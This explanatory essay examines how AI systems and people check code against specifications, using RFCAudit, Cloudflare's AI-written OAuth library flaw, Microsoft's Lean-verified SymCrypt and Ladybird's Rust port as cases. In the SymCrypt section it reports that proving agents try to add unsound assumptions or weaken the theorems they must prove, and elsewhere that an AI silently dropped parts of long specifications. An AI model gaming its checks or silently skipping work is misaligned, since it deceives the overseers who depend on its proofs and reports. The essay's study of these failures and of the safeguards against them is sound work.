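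Those figures now look much too pessimistic. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the test with six newer models. Under the original scoring, the models rejected 20.3% of the programs labeled correct when they had to explain their verdicts and propose fixes, compared with an average of 60.7% in the earlier study. Many of these apparent overcorrections were correct findings, because the labels were wrong. For one collection, the published test code defined its checks but never ran them, and 79 programs that passed a first audit of the labels turned out to be defective. With corrected labels, the models wrongly rejected 3.7% of correct programs when they gave only a verdict and 5.9% when they also gave explanations and fixes. They accepted about 1% of faulty programs.

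Short functions with clear requirements are relatively easy to review. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 changes to Django, a large web framework, at three levels of effort. The models could read the surrounding code and run their own tests. Opus, the strongest, rejected only 2 of the 35 correct changes, but every combination of model and effort accepted at least 45% of the 55 wrong ones. The requirement for each change was a user's problem report, and for 32 of the wrong changes, the report may not have covered the behaviour that stricter tests checked. The models may therefore have been right to accept some of these changes, but it is hard to tell which without a precise specification.

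Published protocol standards are much more precise. *An LLM Agent for Functional Bug Detection in Network Protocols* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, now usually called RFCAudit, that compares code with RFCs, the documents that define internet protocols. A model first briefly summarizes every function, file and directory. For each section of the standard, the system uses the summaries to find the relevant functions, asks the model whether they comply, and fetches more functions if the model can't decide. The model then re-examines each suspected violation before the system reports it.

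The system produced 83 reports on six protocol implementations, and 81.9% of them were correct. Several reports often concerned the same fault, so they covered 47 distinct bugs, 40 of them previously unreported. Developers had confirmed or fixed 20 by the time the researchers submitted the paper. One bug was a missing requirement in the code for Babel, a protocol for finding routes through a network. When a router loses its last usable route but still remembers an unusable one, the standard requires it to send a request that may restore the connection. The code never checked for unusable routes, so the router could stay cut off. Another bug was an extra check in the code for a protocol that detects broken links. The code checked a sender's address where the standard allows it to check only an identifying number, so a connection could fail when an address changed. The extra check looks sensible,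 and a reviewer without the standard could easily approve it.

The researchers also ran the system without its summaries of what the code does, so it had to find code by directory names, file names and function signatures. It then found 26 bugs instead of 47, and its precision fell to 51.4%. The benefit of the summaries weakens the case for fidelity of form where a model does the searching, because the model can write its own summaries of code that departs from the specification. Zheng and colleagues paid about five dollars per protocol for the whole analysis, which took 81 minutes. Their precision figure doesn't measure recall, which is unknown because nobody knows how many bugs the six implementations contain.

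Kamba, Murakami and Sannai (2026), in *Beyond Code Reasoning*, could estimate recall because they tested their system on code from a security contest whose judges had already confirmed 15 vulnerabilities. The code came from ten implementations of rules for the Ethereum blockchain network. The system derives explicit security properties from the specification and then tries to show that the code satisfies each one. It found 8 of the 15 vulnerabilities on its own and all 15 with help from experts. They conclude that the quality of the derived properties limited the system more than the model's reasoning did.

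### What a human reviewer still has to decide

Someone has to check the model's reports. Fifteen of RFCAudit's 83 were wrong, and a person had to read the clause and the code together to identify them. Matching names save less time at this stage because the model has already done the searching, but they still make it easier to see whether the clause and the code correspond.

When the code really has drifted from the specification, a person also has to decide which one to change. Suppose a customer's phone sends a transfer of 80 euros, then mistakenly reuses its key for a different transfer of 50 euros. Garg's low-level design requires the service to return the earlier result, so the customer sees a success message for a payment that never happened. Code that rejects the second request with an error violates the clause as written but treats the customer better. A model can point out the mismatch,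 but the bank has to decide which behaviour it wants. Garg's process therefore ends with a named person, who either has the code fixed or updates the design and remains accountable for the choice.

It helps to record what kind of mismatch the reviewer found. *AgentRFC* (2026), which tests protocols for AI agents, has separate labels for a specification that permits unsafe behaviour, code that breaks a sound specification, and cases where both are at fault. Two further labels cover ambiguous source text and errors made in translating the text into a formal model. A reviewer who can choose only between pass and fail will probably mislabel the reused key as a coding error, and a programmer will then try to fix the code.

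The reviewer must also judge whether the comparison is complete. *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026) reports on an online-banking project whose developers reviewed the specification but never read the generated code line by line. The code appeared correct on the first attempt, but once specifications grew past a few pages, the AI sometimes silently dropped tasks or whole sections. A model that reviews the code could skip a clause in the same way, and a list of findings would not reveal the omission. For the banking service, it would be safer to request a verdict on each of the twenty invariants, along with the lines of code that support it. The reviewer can then check a few of the entries marked as correct, including at least one that seems too obvious to need checking.

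## A missing security check in Cloudflare's AI-written OAuth library

Reviewers can fail to notice that code omits a requirement, even when the specification is public and they know it well. In 2025 Cloudflare, which runs a large network for delivering and protecting websites, released a security library without a check that a well-known standard requires.

The OAuth standard lets an application use part of a person's account on another service without learning the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) gives the example of a printing service that needs someone's pictures from a photo-sharing site. The printing service first registers with the photo site's authorization server and lists the web addresses the server may send people back to. When a customer orders prints, the printing service sends the customer's browser to that server with the service's identifier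 and a return address. The customer logs in and approves, and the server sends the browser to the return address with a short-lived authorization code. The printing service then exchanges the code for an access token, which it uses to fetch the pictures. Anyone who obtains the code is close to getting into the account, so it matters a great deal where the server sends it.

### A library written with Claude

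Cloudflare's library, workers-oauth-provider, does the authorization server's part of this work for programs on Workers, the company's hosting platform. Cloudflare says on the project's page that it wrote the library largely with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and made most corrections by prompting Claude again. Kenton Varda, the engineer who led the project, writes there that he initially expected the code to be terrible. He also insists that security experts who already knew the relevant standards checked every line against them.

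Willison (2025) quotes Varda's estimate that the library took a few days to build and would have taken weeks or months by hand. Varda considered the project close to an ideal job for AI because it implemented a well-known standard on a well-known platform. Conditions were also unusually good for reviewing the code against its specification.

The library keeps the standard's vocabulary, changing parameter names only to suit the programming language, so `redirect_uri`, the standard's name for the return address, becomes `redirectUri`. Its structure differs more from the standard's because each application that uses the library has to supply its own approval page. The library reads the request in `parseAuthRequest`, passes it to the application, and finishes the authorization in `completeAuthorization`.

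### The return address

On 1 May 2025 Cloudflare disclosed a flaw in the library, CVE-2025-4143. According to OSV's *GHSA-4pc9-x2fx-p7vj* (2025), a public copy of the advisory, an OAuth server should compare the return address with the application's registered list both when the authorization request arrives and when the application exchanges the authorization code for a token. The library did this only at the exchange. The earlier check is much more important because it controls where the authorization code is sent, and an attacker may already have the code by the time of the exchange.

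The attack worked only if the victim had already approved an application on a server built with the library, and the server automatically approved applications that the user had approved before. The library leaves the approval step to the server's own code, and many servers do approve automatically. The attacker also had to lure the victim to a malicious website, which could send the victim's browser to the server in the name of the trusted application but with the attacker's return address. The server would approve the request and send the authorization code to the attacker, who could then impersonate the victim.

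The attack may work even without automatic approval. Hardt describes a similar attack in which the victim sees an ordinary request from a trusted application and approves it because nothing on the page looks wrong. Cloudflare rated the flaw's severity as medium, 6.0 out of 10, according to the US government's record, NVD's *CVE-2025-4143 Detail*. OpenCVE (2025) lists no known exploitation, but that assessment dates from the day of disclosure.

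According to a note in the advisory, the library's author knew the requirement and thought about it a lot during the design, but "forgot to actually make sure the check was in the code". It is unclear from the note whether he ever asked Claude for the check.

### The PKCE flaw

Cloudflare disclosed another flaw on the same day, in the library's support for PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), which protects stolen authorization codes from being used. The application generates a random secret $v$ and sends the server only $H(v)$, a hash from which nobody can practically recover $v$. To exchange the authorization code, the application must reveal $v$, and the server checks that its hash matches $H(v)$, so a thief who has only the code cannot exchange it.

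GCVE's *Cloudflare workers-oauth-provider 0.0.5* records that an attacker could make the library skip the PKCE test, which removed the protection completely. PKCE was optional in OAuth 2.0 but is required in the draft of OAuth 2.1, which the library implements. PKCE would not have stopped the attack on the return address, because an attacker who writes the request can also choose $v$. Cloudflare fixed both flaws in version 0.0.5.

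The PKCE flaw is harder to find by looking for missing checks. The library contained the PKCE check, so a reviewer with a list of requirements could have ticked it off without noticing that it could be bypassed.

### The standard beside the code

The following table compares the main clauses on return addresses in Hardt's standard, RFC 6749, with the library's behaviour before version 0.0.5. The table is a reconstruction based on the advisory, and Cloudflare did not lay out its code this way.

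| Clause | What the server must do | What the library did |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1.2.2 | Make applications that cannot keep a secret register their return addresses | Kept a list of allowed addresses for each application |
| 3.1.2.3 | Compare the return address in an authorization request with the registered ones | Nothing |
| 3.1.2.4 | If the address does not match, do not send the browser there automatically | Nothing, since it never looked for a mismatch |
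| 4.1.3 | At the exchange, require the same return address as in the original request, if that request contained one | Compared the address with the registered list |

In this layout the omission stands out, as a deleted check would in version A of the pump rule.

The advisory does not discuss whether the check in the last row is strict enough. RFC 6749 requires the address at the exchange to be identical to the one in the original request, while the advisory describes a comparison with the registered list. That is a weaker test, because an address can be on the list without being the one in the original request. This is not necessarily a defect, because the library follows OAuth 2.1, whose rules may differ. OAuth 2.1 was itself still a draft in October 2026, when Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt (2026) published draft 17 of *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework*. A reviewer would first have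 to settle which document counts as the specification.

The structure of RFC 6749 also makes the missing check easy to overlook. Section 4.1 describes the procedure in five steps. The last step includes the comparison at the exchange, but none includes the comparison when the request arrives. The detailed text for that stage requires the server only to ensure that "all required parameters are present and valid", and it lists the return address as optional. The requirement to compare is in clause 3.1.2.3, several pages earlier, and again in the security advice near the end. For an older procedure called the implicit grant, the standard repeats the requirement at the point where it applies.

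A programmer who faithfully copied the five steps of section 4.1 could therefore have produced the same gap as Cloudflare's library, though there is no evidence that this happened. Keeping a specification's structure is not enough if the programmer copies only the step-by-step part, so the list of clauses has to come from the whole document.

Nobody has shown that a clause-by-clause layout would have caught the flaw. Anyone who draws up the table after the disclosure knows which rows to include, but a reviewer in early 2025 would have needed a much longer table, because RFC 6749 is more than 70 pages long and the library implements several other standards. A tired reviewer might also have entered the comparison at the exchange in the row for section 3.1.2.3 by mistake, since both concern the return address and the registered list.

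### Why omissions are hard to see

Reviewers who read a program line by line can miss code that should be there but isn't. Cloudflare's reviewers could have missed the absent check even if every line of the library was correct and they were as careful as the company says. To find the gap, a reviewer had to start from the relevant clause in the specification and look for the code that implements it. Even with the specification, reviewers in Garg's banking study missed nearly half of the drifts.

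The comparison at the exchange probably made the gap harder to notice. A reviewer checking whether the library compared return addresses could search for `redirectUri`, find a working comparison, and move on. To find the flaw, the reviewer would need to check whether the library makes that comparison before it sends out the authorization code. Names that match the standard could have given false reassurance, because a reviewer searching for them would find the check that was present.

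Expertise may have a similar effect, because an author who remembers deciding that a check is necessary can easily believe that it is in the code. This is speculation about one person's memory, but it would be a reason to have someone other than the designer go through the specification's clauses. Some tools can also report clauses that have no matching code.

Ordinary tests would not have exposed the omission either. A legitimate application sends a registered address, so everything works the same with or without the check. Only a test that sends an unregistered address and verifies that the server refuses it would fail.

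Dividing the work between the library and the application adds another difficulty. Someone reading the library may assume the application checks the address on its approval page, while the application's developers assume the library has already checked it.

### What outside engineers found

After the fixes, an OAuth specialist who had spent years in the standard's working group wrote a critical review of the library. itsadok (2025) posted it to the discussion site Hacker News on 8 June as *A look at Cloudflare's AI-coded OAuth library*. From a brief look, the specialist found the code fairly well structured and liked the design of the encryption, but the tests seemed badly inadequate. They covered basic functions, whereas the specialist would expect at least one test for every "MUST" and "MUST NOT" in the standard. The specialist also suspected that quite a few required checks were still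 missing.

One of the specialist's findings resembles the flaw in the return address, in that a check existed but was missing where it mattered most. The library had a setting to switch off the implicit grant, but it checked the setting only in an optional helper function, not where it issued tokens.

The specialist also found that the library's random token identifiers favoured some characters over others, and doubted that experienced security staff had really reviewed every line. In the usual form of this mistake, a program picks one of 62 characters by dividing a random number from 0 to 255 by 62 and using the remainder. Since 256 is not a multiple of 62, eight characters come up five times in 256 and the rest four times. RFC 6749 limits an attacker's chance of guessing a token to $2^{-128}$. With this bias, a token of $n$ characters meets the limit if

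$$n \ge \frac{128}{\log_2(256/5)} \approx 22.5$$

so it needs 23 characters, compared with 22 if all characters are equally likely. The specialist did not think that the bias made the tokens guessable in practice. A sufficiently long token can therefore comply with the standard despite the bias, and a reviewer who only compared the code with the standard might reasonably have let it pass. The development history is stronger evidence against Cloudflare's account. On the first day, one developer added 21 changes directly to the main version, with no visible sign of review, although a review may have taken place later or elsewhere.

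In Ory's *Cloudflare, please don't vibe code your own crypto*, the founder of Ory, which sells identity software and so has a commercial interest, criticised the library partly because its public source code contains a fixed key used when encrypting stored data. The OAuth specialist considered the same key harmless because the design's security does not depend on keeping it secret. RFC 6749 does not cover how a library should encrypt an application's stored data, so neither expert could cite a clause to support their view. Nobody disputes that the missing check on the return address was a flaw, because the standard explicitly requires that check.

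We can't tell from one incident how much AI authorship, the layout of the code and ordinary human oversight each contributed. Claude may have left out a check that an expert would have written without thinking, or the author may have forgotten to ask for it. The advisory describes the error as a well-known, basic mistake, so it could easily have happened without AI. The specialist recalled hundreds of security bugs in a former employer's OAuth software, despite expert review and a huge number of automated tests. He thought Cloudflare's library was probably no worse than if a human had written it.

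### Later findings

In October 2025, the contributor roerohan (2025) reported that `completeAuthorization` did not check the return address the application passed to it. The May fix had evidently added a check of the address when the library first read the request. But some applications then sent the request details through the user's browser and accepted them back without checking them, so an attacker could change the address in between. The contributor proposed checking the address again just before the library creates the authorization code.

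Varda agreed that this was a reasonable precaution but objected that applications are responsible for keeping the request safe. He added that an attacker could often register a malicious application with any return address, which the new check would not prevent. The contributor replied that this was a separate problem and that the library should protect developers from a common mistake. Cloudflare's maintainers accepted the change on 20 October.

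A clause-by-clause table would probably not have revealed this weakness. After May, a reviewer could have filled in the row for section 3.1.2.3 by citing a real check at the right stage. RFC 6749 describes a single server and has no clause for a library that passes a request to someone else's code and then gets it back. When code divides the work differently from its specification, the reviewer also has to ask whether a check still holds after each handover.

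As of June 2026, stack.watch's *CloudFlare Workers Oauth Provider* listed two vulnerabilities for 2025 and none for 2026. The two are the flaws from May, so the October change did not add to the count. Someone may still have found further weaknesses that are not listed. A copy of the project's page in Ecosyste.ms' *OAuth provider library for Cloudflare Workers* shows that in March 2026 the page still included the statement that experts had reviewed every line.

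By mid-2026 the library had grown to about 4,100 lines, with some 6,400 lines of tests. Cloudflare explains in *AGENTS.md*, its guide for contributors and their AI tools, that it keeps all the library's code in one file to make security review easier. But the guide lists the standards only as whole documents and groups the tests by feature, so a reviewer still has to search for the code for clause 3.1.2.3.

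## Microsoft's cryptography: a formal specification that copies the published standard

Cloudflare's reviewers had to compare a standard written in English with the code that customers would run. Microsoft splits this comparison into two steps for SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows and Azure Linux. People compare the published standard with a short formal version of it, and a proof shows that the shipped code correctly implements the formal version. Because the formal version keeps the standard's names, order and loops, the shipped code can use different ones.

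In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) describe how this works for eight families of algorithms. One is ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key in a way that should withstand attacks by quantum computers. NIST, the US standards agency, published the ML-KEM standard in 2024. According to Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* (2026), test versions of Windows were using the verified ML-KEM code by July 2026.

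### From the standard to the shipped code

Ho and colleagues first write the standard in Lean, a language for programs and mathematical proofs. They try to match the standard line by line and symbol by symbol, so that a reviewer can read the two side by side. They keep a loop from the standard even where Lean offers something simpler, and prove separately that the simpler form is equivalent. They also write the specification independently of the production code. If the standard works with strings of bits, so does the specification, even if the code packs the bits into bytes.

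Engineers write the production code in Rust, a language whose compiler rules out many memory errors. Two programs then translate this code into Lean. Charon extracts the compiler's intermediate version of it, and Aeneas turns that version into mathematical functions. For example, a Rust function that changes an array in place becomes a Lean function that takes one array and returns another.

Lean now contains two descriptions of the same algorithm, one from the standard and one from the code, and the remaining step is to prove that they agree. For example, one theorem is about a transform that ML-KEM applies to polynomials. If the input array represents a valid polynomial, the Rust function finishes without crashing and returns an array that represents the specification's result. The theorem covers every valid input, whereas a test covers only one. Lean's kernel, a small program that checks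 proofs, accepts the theorem only if every step of the proof follows.

AI agents do much of this work, but people need to review only part of what the agents write.

| Task | Who or what does it | What people review |
|---|---|---|
| Write the standard in Lean | Experts or AI agents | The whole text, against the standard |
| Describe processor instructions | Experts, with help from AI agents | Each description, against the manufacturer's manual |
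| State what each public function must do | AI agents | Each statement |
| Translate the Rust code into Lean | Charon and Aeneas (deterministic) | Not the output, but they rely on both tools being correct |
| Divide the proof into smaller claims and prove them | AI agents | Nothing that Lean can check |
| Check the proofs | Lean's kernel (deterministic) | Nothing, but they rely on the kernel |

An agent working on a proof may not edit the specification, the assumptions or the Rust code without a person's approval. This rule is necessary because, as Ho and colleagues report, models still try to add unsound assumptions or weaken the claim they are supposed to prove.

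### One step of the transform

ML-KEM does much of its arithmetic on polynomials with 256 coefficients, each a whole number from 0 to 3328. The arithmetic is modulo 3329, so each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 3329. The number-theoretic transform converts a polynomial into a different list of 256 numbers, and multiplying two polynomials in that form takes much less computation.

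The table below shows the main lines of the algorithm from NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Key-Encapsulation Mechanism* next to the Lean version. It omits the hat that `f` has in both versions and some labels that the proofs use.

| Line | NIST's pseudocode | Lean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | i ← 1 | `let mut i := 1` |
| 3 | for (len ← 128; len ≥ 2; len ← len/2) | `for len in [128 : >1 : /= 2] do` |
| 4 | for (start ← 0; start < 256; start ← start + 2·len) | `for start in [0 : 256 : 2*len] do` |
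| 5 | zeta ← ζ^BitRev₇(i) mod q | `let zeta := ζ ^ (bitRev 7 i)` |
| 6 | i ← i + 1 | `i := i + 1` |
| 7 | for (j ← start; j < start + len; j++) | `for j in [start : start+len] do` |
| 8 | t ← zeta · f[j + len] | `let t := zeta * f[j + len]` |
| 9 | f[j + len] ← f[j] − t | `f := f.set (j + len) (f[j] - t)` |
| 10 | f[j] ← f[j] + t | `f := f.set j (f[j] + t)` |

The match is close but not exact. The Lean version has `>1` where the standard has "≥ 2", which is the same condition for whole numbers. It omits "mod q" from line 5 because its number type already does arithmetic modulo 3329. A reviewer has to learn these conventions once and can then compare the two versions directly.

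The outer loop makes seven passes over the array, with `len` falling from 128 to 2. The middle loop divides the array into blocks and assigns each one a power of 17 (the standard's ζ). The inner loop updates pairs of coefficients that lie `len` places apart. Each pass updates 128 pairs, so the whole transform makes 896 updates.

For the first update, `i` is 1. BitRev₇ reverses the seven binary digits of `i`, turning 0000001 into 1000000, which is 64. Dividing 17⁶⁴ by 3329 leaves a remainder of 1729, so `zeta` is 1729. If `f[0]` is 5 and `f[128]` is 2, lines 8 to 10 give

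$$t = 1729 \cdot 2 = 3458 \equiv 129, \qquad f[128] = 5 - 129 = -124 \equiv 3205, \qquad f[0] = 5 + 129 = 134$$

Lines 8 to 10 are the three assignments used earlier to illustrate terse symbols. The mistake described there, swapping the last two, would set `f[128]` to 134 − 129 = 5 instead of 3205.

### Why the fast code looks different

To reduce 3458 to 129, a program would normally divide by 3329 and keep the remainder. The time that a processor needs for a division can depend on the numbers, so an attacker who measures it might learn something about a secret key. Cryptographic code therefore avoids division. Ho and colleagues give a simplified example of a replacement:

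$$\text{quotient} = \left\lfloor \frac{x \cdot 1290168}{2^{32}} \right\rfloor, \qquad \text{result} = x - 3329 \cdot \text{quotient}$$

The constant 1290168 is 2³²/3329, rounded up. Dividing by 2³² is safe because the processor only has to drop the last 32 binary digits. For x = 3458 the quotient is 1 and the result is 129, as before.

These formulas look nothing like NIST's pseudocode, and it is hard to tell from reading them when they are correct. The theorem that Ho and colleagues prove about this function applies only when x is less than 2 · 3329 = 6658. The function can fail on much larger values. If `f[128]` were 1729 instead of 2, the product would be 1729² = 2,989,441. The quotient would be 898, and since 3329 · 898 is 2,989,442, the result would be −1 instead of 3328. The function would then fail because it uses numbers that can't be negative. A reviewer who tried a few small values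 would probably never notice. Because the theorem limits x, the proof for any code that calls the function has to show that x is below the limit.

The proofs exposed a real mistake of this sort in code for FrodoKEM, an alternative to ML-KEM. A function compares two lists without revealing through its timing where they differ. It combines all the differences into one 16-bit number, subtracts 1 and drops the last 8 bits instead of the last 16. If the differences cover all 16 bits, the combined number is 65,535, and the function returns 255, which is its code for "equal". If it dropped 16 bits, it would return 0. Although the function is only a few lines long, a reader could easily miss the mistake.

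SymCrypt's transform departs from the standard in other ways too. It uses processor instructions that handle several coefficients at once and has separate versions for different kinds of processor. NIST itself allows programmers to replace line 5 with a table of precomputed powers. The developers of the programming language Go (2023) chose names and layout to make their ML-KEM code easy to review against the draft standard. But speed and secrecy limit how closely shipped cryptographic code can follow its standard, and even the Go code avoids division by multiplying by 5039 and dropping 24 binary digits.

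Microsoft's method removes this limit by keeping the standard's form only in the text that people compare with it. The ML-KEM standard has 3,628 lines of text, the formal specification 308, the Rust code 2,349 and the proofs 25,389. To check whether the Rust code follows the standard, a reviewer reads the 308 lines, the main theorems and a separate specification for SHA-3, which ML-KEM uses. If an engineer later rewrites the transform for a new processor, the specification stays the same and agents repair the proof, so nobody has to compare the code with the standard again. If the agents fail, either the proof needs more work or the new code is wrong.

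Instead of relying on similar-looking code, developers can use a proof or require two programs to produce identical output. Unlike a comparison of outputs, a proof covers inputs that nobody has tried.

### An earlier project with the same aim

People wrote formal specifications that look like their standards before they used AI agents to do it. Whitley (2023), in *Cryptographic Standards in HOL*, translated five standards, including those for RSA encryption and secure hashing, into the language of Isabelle, another system for checking proofs. Whitley used the standards' own function and variable names wherever possible and explained the few exceptions in comments, so that even readers who had never used Isabelle could see that the translation matched. As in the pump example, such comments help a reviewer tell a deliberate difference from a mistake.

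Besides keeping its specifications close to the standard, Whitley's project proves facts that should hold if the translation is right, such as that decryption reverses encryption. It also checks the specifications against official test data, including cases that should fail. Ho and colleagues use both kinds of check, and they also prove that NIST's pseudocode for the transform computes the algebraic operation that the standard describes. Whitley supplied specifications for others to use in proofs about their code, whereas Ho and colleagues carry out the proofs for code that ships.

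### Mistakes in copying the standard

If the formal specification is wrong, a perfect proof shows only that the code matches the wrong specification. Even experts make mistakes in specifications. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) describes errors in the formal ML-KEM specification for libcrux, a cryptographic library from Cryspen, also known as CE Labs. Cryspen's chief research scientist had added the specification in 2024.

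One error was in decompression, which expands a number y of d bits to the range from 0 to 3328. NIST defines the result as 3329 · y/2ᵈ, rounded to the nearest whole number. The formal specification did the rounding by hand, using the usual method of adding half the divisor before dividing and dropping the remainder. The divisor is 2ᵈ, so it should have added 2ᵈ⁻¹. It added 1664 instead, which is correct for the compression function just above, where the divisor is 3329. For d = 1, an input of 0 gave 832 instead of 0.

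The mistake arose where the specification departed from the standard's form. NIST's formula uses a rounding sign and does not contain the constant 1664. If the author had kept the rounding as a separate operation, there would have been no constant to copy wrongly.

The other error in the specification was an omission. NIST's encryption algorithm applies the inverse number-theoretic transform in two nearly identical lines, but the specification applies it only in the first. A reviewer comparing the two texts side by side has a good chance of noticing the missing symbol.

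The Rust code was right in both places. Trying to complete the proofs would therefore have revealed the errors, because correct code does not match an incorrect specification. But by default the project's build process accepted the relevant proofs without checking them. Symbolic Software, which was in a bitter public dispute with Cryspen, overstates one point. It reports that the wrong constant changes every result for d = 11, but 0 still gives 0. The errors are still easy to confirm from the standard. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* had already acknowledged that the company had not verified all of libcrux and pointed to its documentation for the details, but Symbolic Software found that this documentation listed the affected modules as fully verified.

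Testing the specifications against official data is a defence that takes less work. The Lean specifications are executable, so Ho and colleagues can run them on published inputs and compare the results with the published outputs. Both libcrux errors change the result for almost every message, so a few such runs would almost certainly have exposed them.

Test data are less reliable for unusual cases. SymCrypt's code for the SHA-3 family of hash functions had a bug that made some output bytes wrong, but only when a program collected the output in several calls and one call started partway through an eight-byte block. The agent working on the proof could not complete it for this case, and drafted a bug report with a one-line fix. SymCrypt's developers found the same bug independently by comparing the outputs of different implementations.

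None of these checks protects against a mistake in the standard. NIST's draft for ML-KEM accidentally swapped the rows and columns of a matrix. Go's developers departed from the draft there and explained why in a comment. A faithful Lean copy would have included the same mistake, and the usual supporting theorems might not have revealed it, because decryption still works if key generation and encryption use the same swapped matrix.

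### True theorems that prove too little

Reviewers also have to read the statements of the main theorems, since a theorem can be true and establish little about the code. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes similar work at the company Runtime Verification. One function in the study decides how far a cryptographic protocol should shrink its data in each round. An AI prover called Aleph proved that the function's result never exceeds either of two limits. The protocol needs both guarantees, but a function that always returned zero would satisfy them too. Four further theorems about the function were still unproved in May 2026.

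SymCrypt's theorem for decapsulation, the step in which the receiver recovers the shared key, is much stronger. If the function succeeds, its output must be what the standard prescribes. A function that always reported an error would meet that condition, so Ho and colleagues also state when the function may fail. The only errors it may return are an invalid-argument error if the message or the output buffer has the wrong length, and a memory error if memory has run out.

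The same theorem assumes that the program has already validated the key, as the standard requires. A reviewer has to notice this assumption and confirm that the code for creating and loading keys satisfies it. The validation requirement, like the one that Cloudflare missed, applies before the steps that a reviewer of this function would be reading. To make such assumptions easier to find, Microsoft generates web pages that list each theorem's conditions for engineers who don't use Lean.

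Assumptions can also contradict each other. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) describes using AI agents to translate NIST's online handbook of mathematical functions into Lean. One handbook entry lists the zeros of a function in order of increasing absolute value, but the AI draft assumed they were listed in order of their real parts. No such list can exist, because the function has zeros whose real parts are as close to 0 as you like, so none can come first. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the theorem's proof was valid but established nothing about the zeros.

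Every AI judge that compared this draft with the handbook accepted it. A mechanical test caught the problem by replacing the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary claim and finding that the proof still worked. A person comparing the two texts phrase by phrase would also have had a fair chance of catching it, since the draft said "real part" where the handbook said "absolute value".

Mei and Douglas measured how often such checks accept wrong statements, using 471 statements that included earlier mistakes and deliberately altered versions. GPT-5.5 alone accepted 178 statements, of which 28 (15.7%) were wrong. A combination of AI judges, numerical tests and mechanical checks for empty theorems accepted 105, of which 5 (4.8%) were wrong. But the combination also flagged 45% of the correct statements, compared with 18% for GPT-5.5 alone. A check this strict creates a lot of extra review, though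 newer models may do better.

AI agents can do much of that review. In the handbook project, agents audit the lists of unresolved problems. These lists often mix simple mistakes, such as a wrong convention, with serious ones, such as an assumption that the handbook does not mention. The agents correct the simple mistakes and send the others, with an analysis, to a person. A corrected statement has to go through all the checks again.

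### Assumptions that nobody proves

Lean lets authors add axioms, which are statements it accepts without proof. A single false axiom can make every proof that depends on it worthless, so people have to review axioms as carefully as the specification.

Processor instructions are the main source of such assumptions in SymCrypt. Lean has no built-in description of Intel or Arm instructions, so someone has to describe each one that the code uses. Ho and colleagues wrote 133 of these descriptions, 122 as ordinary Rust code and 11 as axioms. Most of the Rust descriptions copy the manufacturer's pseudocode line by line, which again makes the two easier for a person to compare. The researchers also run the Rust descriptions and the real instructions and compare the results. They write the descriptions separately from the code that uses them, which reduces the risk of assuming something just because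 a proof needs it.

Symbolic Software (2026) reports that a fault at this boundary, in libcrux's layer for processor instructions, caused silent failures in production. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) counts thirteen vulnerabilities in two of Cryspen's libraries, nine in code that the proofs did not cover and four in the specifications and proofs. Kobeissi works for Symbolic Software and is not a neutral observer, but the split suggests that users of a "verified" library should first ask which parts the proofs cover.

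The proof also assumes that Aeneas translates the Rust code into Lean correctly. If the translation were wrong, Lean would check a proof about a different program. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes mismatches between Rust code and its translation by hax, the comparable tool that Cryspen uses. Those findings show that translators can have such faults, but not that Aeneas does.

Sometimes a person does part of the translation by hand. When Klaus and colleagues were verifying the Plonky3 toolkit, Aeneas could not process a general-purpose function, so they rewrote its mathematical core as a simpler function and proved that one correct. They consider the two functions equivalent, but the proof does not cover that equivalence. A reviewer has to check it by comparing the two pieces of code by eye, which is easier when they have a similar form.

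Finally, the proofs cover what the code computes but not how long it takes. If a programmer put the division by 3329 back into the transform, the code would still satisfy the theorem, but it might leak a secret through its timing. SymCrypt's developers test the compiled programs for such leaks separately.

### The work that remains for people

Writing proofs used to be the main obstacle to this approach. Ho and colleagues needed about six months to verify the first version of the transform. By September 2026, an agent could specify, program and verify a whole new algorithm in about a week, followed by a few days of human review. Ho and colleagues estimate that verification costs a few dollars per line of Rust, which would come to several thousand dollars for ML-KEM. The cost is probably falling, since Claude Opus 5 completed a set of seven hard proofs for about 40% of what Opus 4.8 had cost.

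AI systems are also taking over more kinds of work. In May 2026, Klaus and colleagues reported that AI provers handled routine arithmetic and control flow well, while people still had to find loop invariants (conditions that remain true each time a loop repeats), choose the axioms and design the specifications. Ho and colleagues already leave the invariants to agents, but experts still design and review the specifications.

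In the handbook project, checking that statements match the handbook lags behind proving them. Mei and Douglas have complete proofs for 1,142 statements, but only 641 have passed the checks against the handbook, so at least 501 proven statements have not yet been shown to be the right ones. For a cryptographic standard, the equivalent task is comparing a few hundred lines of Lean with NIST's text.

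## Ladybird's JavaScript engine: an AI translation that imitates the original code

When the specification is an old program being translated into another programming language, a team can run both versions on the same input and compare the results automatically. This takes much less work than a correctness proof like Microsoft's. The makers of the Ladybird web browser did this in early 2026, when they used AI to translate part of the browser's JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust.

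Ladybird is an open-source browser whose developers wrote their own engine instead of adapting an existing one. They wanted to replace C++ with a safer language because C++ allows memory errors that a malicious web page can exploit. In *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*, Kling (2026) recounts that the project rejected Rust in 2024 as a poor fit for the browser's design and tried Apple's Swift before returning to Rust as the pragmatic choice. Andreas Kling founded the project and did the translation himself.

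### Two weeks of small prompts

Kling translated the part of the engine that prepares a web page's JavaScript to run. Given the line `total = price + 5`, the lexer splits the text into five pieces: `total`, `=`, `price`, `+` and `5`. The parser uses JavaScript's grammar to arrange these pieces into a syntax tree, with the assignment to `total` at the top and the addition below it. The bytecode generator turns the tree into bytecode, a list of simple instructions that the engine carries out. Kling also translated the scope collector, which determines which variable each name refers to.

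Kling started with these parts because they depend relatively little on the rest of the browser and because test262, the official JavaScript conformance test suite, covers them well. He used two AI coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, but he decided what to translate, in what order, and what the Rust code should look like, directing the agents with hundreds of small prompts. Afterwards, he ran several rounds of review in which different models looked for mistakes and bad patterns in the code.

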